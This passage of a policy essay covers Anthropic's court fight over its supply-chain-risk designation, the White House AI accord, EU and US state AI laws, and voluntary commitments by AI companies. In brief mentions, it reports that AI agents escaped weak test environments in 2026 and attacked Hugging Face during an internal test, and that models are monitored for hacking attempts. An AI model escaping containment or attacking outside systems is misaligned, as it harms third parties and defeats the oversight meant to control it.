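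Lin also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose other suppliers.

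In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

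Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a system. The D.C. Circuit majority therefore required no bad intent, only that the way Anthropic trained Claude might constrain an operation. It also treated the Department of War's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

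The statutes differ, so the two courts could reach different results on the law, but their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech. The appeals court concluded that the designation it reviewed was a response to Anthropic refusing a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy. The timing partly supports the appeals court, because Hegseth made his threat over the contract two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei had already written and spoken publicly about the same limits by then, and Michael counted the company's publicity against it in his memorandum. Anthropic's refusal probably started the conflict, but it does not explain why the punishment reached so far beyond the contract.

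On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

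For now, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts, but it cannot forbid contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one win to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. The precedent may matter more than the exclusion. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

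The dispute could also discourage companies from being candid about risk, because a company that expects the government to quote its warnings in court has a reason to publish fewer of them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump opposed the rehearing and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

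### How other limits compare

The table applies the four questions to Anthropic's limits and to the main alternatives.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who checks | Who can remove it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract terms | The Department of War and its contractors | In practice, the department | The two sides together, or the department by changing supplier | A contract dispute or loss of the supplier |
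| White House accord | Six companies | Company teams, and an outside auditor that works with each company | Any company, for itself | None in law |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models on the EU market | European Commission | European Parliament and member states | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most capable models | State officials, and outside auditors in Illinois | The state's legislature, or Congress | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
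| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which removed it in February 2026 | Damage to its reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders working inside the company | Each company, for itself | Damage to its reputation |

Only Anthropic's contract terms were written to restrain the armed forces. The others bind companies, and the EU act exempts military uses. These measures could still make AI safer for everyone, but would not stop a government from abusing a system that works as intended.

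### The White House accord

Four days after Anthropic's defeat in Washington, Amodei joined Trump at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

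The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. One company's auditor might spend months with its engineers while another's reads a summary of the engineers' work, and both companies could say they had complied. Trump also signed the accord, but all four of its layers impose duties on companies, and none limits what a government may do with their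 models.

The accord could still be useful. An outside auditor might have noticed the weak test environments from which AI agents escaped in 2026, and a director who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Such a law would need to specify who approves the auditors, who reads their reports and what happens to a company that ignores them.

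### European and state laws

The European Union has gone further with the AI Act, which has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can examine models, impose fines, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. No company can cancel these rules, and changing them takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

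State fines are small for the largest developers, which weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would have to spend $5 million to comply with a rule. The European maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million, so a company that cared only about money should comply if it saw more than about a 1 in 120 chance of paying it. A single $1 million fine under California's law would cost less than complying, even if the company were certain to pay it. The real incentive is stronger than in this example because California can fine a company for each violation and a public case also damages its reputation.

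Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) notes that Europe leads in regulation but depends on foreign companies for the basic infrastructure of AI. This dependence makes the European Commission's strongest penalty hard to use. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw its best model, European hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would lose it.

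The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but some states have acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. The Illinois approach resembles the third layer of the White House accord, except that it imposes a legal duty, so companies cannot choose to withdraw.

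The federal government could still override all three. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down. But a state that expects a lawsuit may write a weaker law or enforce it less.

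A single national law would spare developers from having to satisfy 50 legislatures. Whether it strengthened oversight would depend on what replaced the state rules. Congress could extend Illinois's audits to the whole country by copying them into federal law, or it could abolish them and leave only the accord, which is a promise rather than a legal duty.

### What companies promise on their own

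A company can make or withdraw a promise faster than a legislature can pass a law. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. It dropped that promise, and Anthropic would not commit to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

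A respectable reason for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But this reason applies to most voluntary limits, and it becomes more persuasive as competition intensifies, which is when the limits matter most. Anthropic gave up this important limit on itself in the same week that it refused to give up two limits on its customer. No regulator had to approve the change, and nobody outside the company could have prevented it.

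The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 are more promising. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can examine unreleased models and watch how the company responds to a failed test, whereas an outsider may see only the finished product. Such access would have been valuable in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still part of an internal test.

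An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom it can dismiss after an unwelcome report, is closer to a consultant than an inspector. The commitment to outside evaluation would be much stronger if evaluators could report serious dangers directly to a regulator and if someone other than the company paid them. Even then, they would mainly watch the developer and would not see what the Department of War did with a model on its own classified network.

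### Whether technology firms and populists both want weak regulators

In his Social Europe article, the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large technology firms and populist politicians share an interest in weak institutions, though he does not claim that they conspire. Populist leaders describe regulators, independent courts and international bodies as obstacles to decisive action, while the firms see them as obstacles to growth.

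Some American evidence supports him. The accord spared the companies a binding law and let the president announce a success without creating a regulator. Trump's order against state AI laws offered much of the industry what it had lobbied for. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules.

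Other firms, and sometimes the same ones, have asked for binding rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. Since some rules favour large companies, a company's support for a particular bill, with penalties that would apply to itself, is better evidence of sincerity than a call for regulation in general.

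Not all populists want weak rules on AI. Almost every Republican senator voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Steve Bannon, one of Trump's best-known populist supporters, had campaigned against it. Many populists distrust technology companies at least as much as they distrust regulators.

The Anthropic case fits Fortunato's claim least well on the courts, because companies that would rather not have a powerful AI regulator evidently still want judges who can stop a president from ruining them. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic against the government. One of them, CCIA, later criticised the appeals court's decision in a paper titled *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their competitor.

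Fortunato's claim is therefore right about some rules on companies but too broad about institutions. The firms want few limits on themselves and strong limits on the government's power over them. A populist president may be happy to leave the firms alone but not to limit his own power over them. Without a regulator or a clear statute, the terms of their relationship depend largely on the president's goodwill. In April 2026, the administration discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model while defending the company's exclusion in court.
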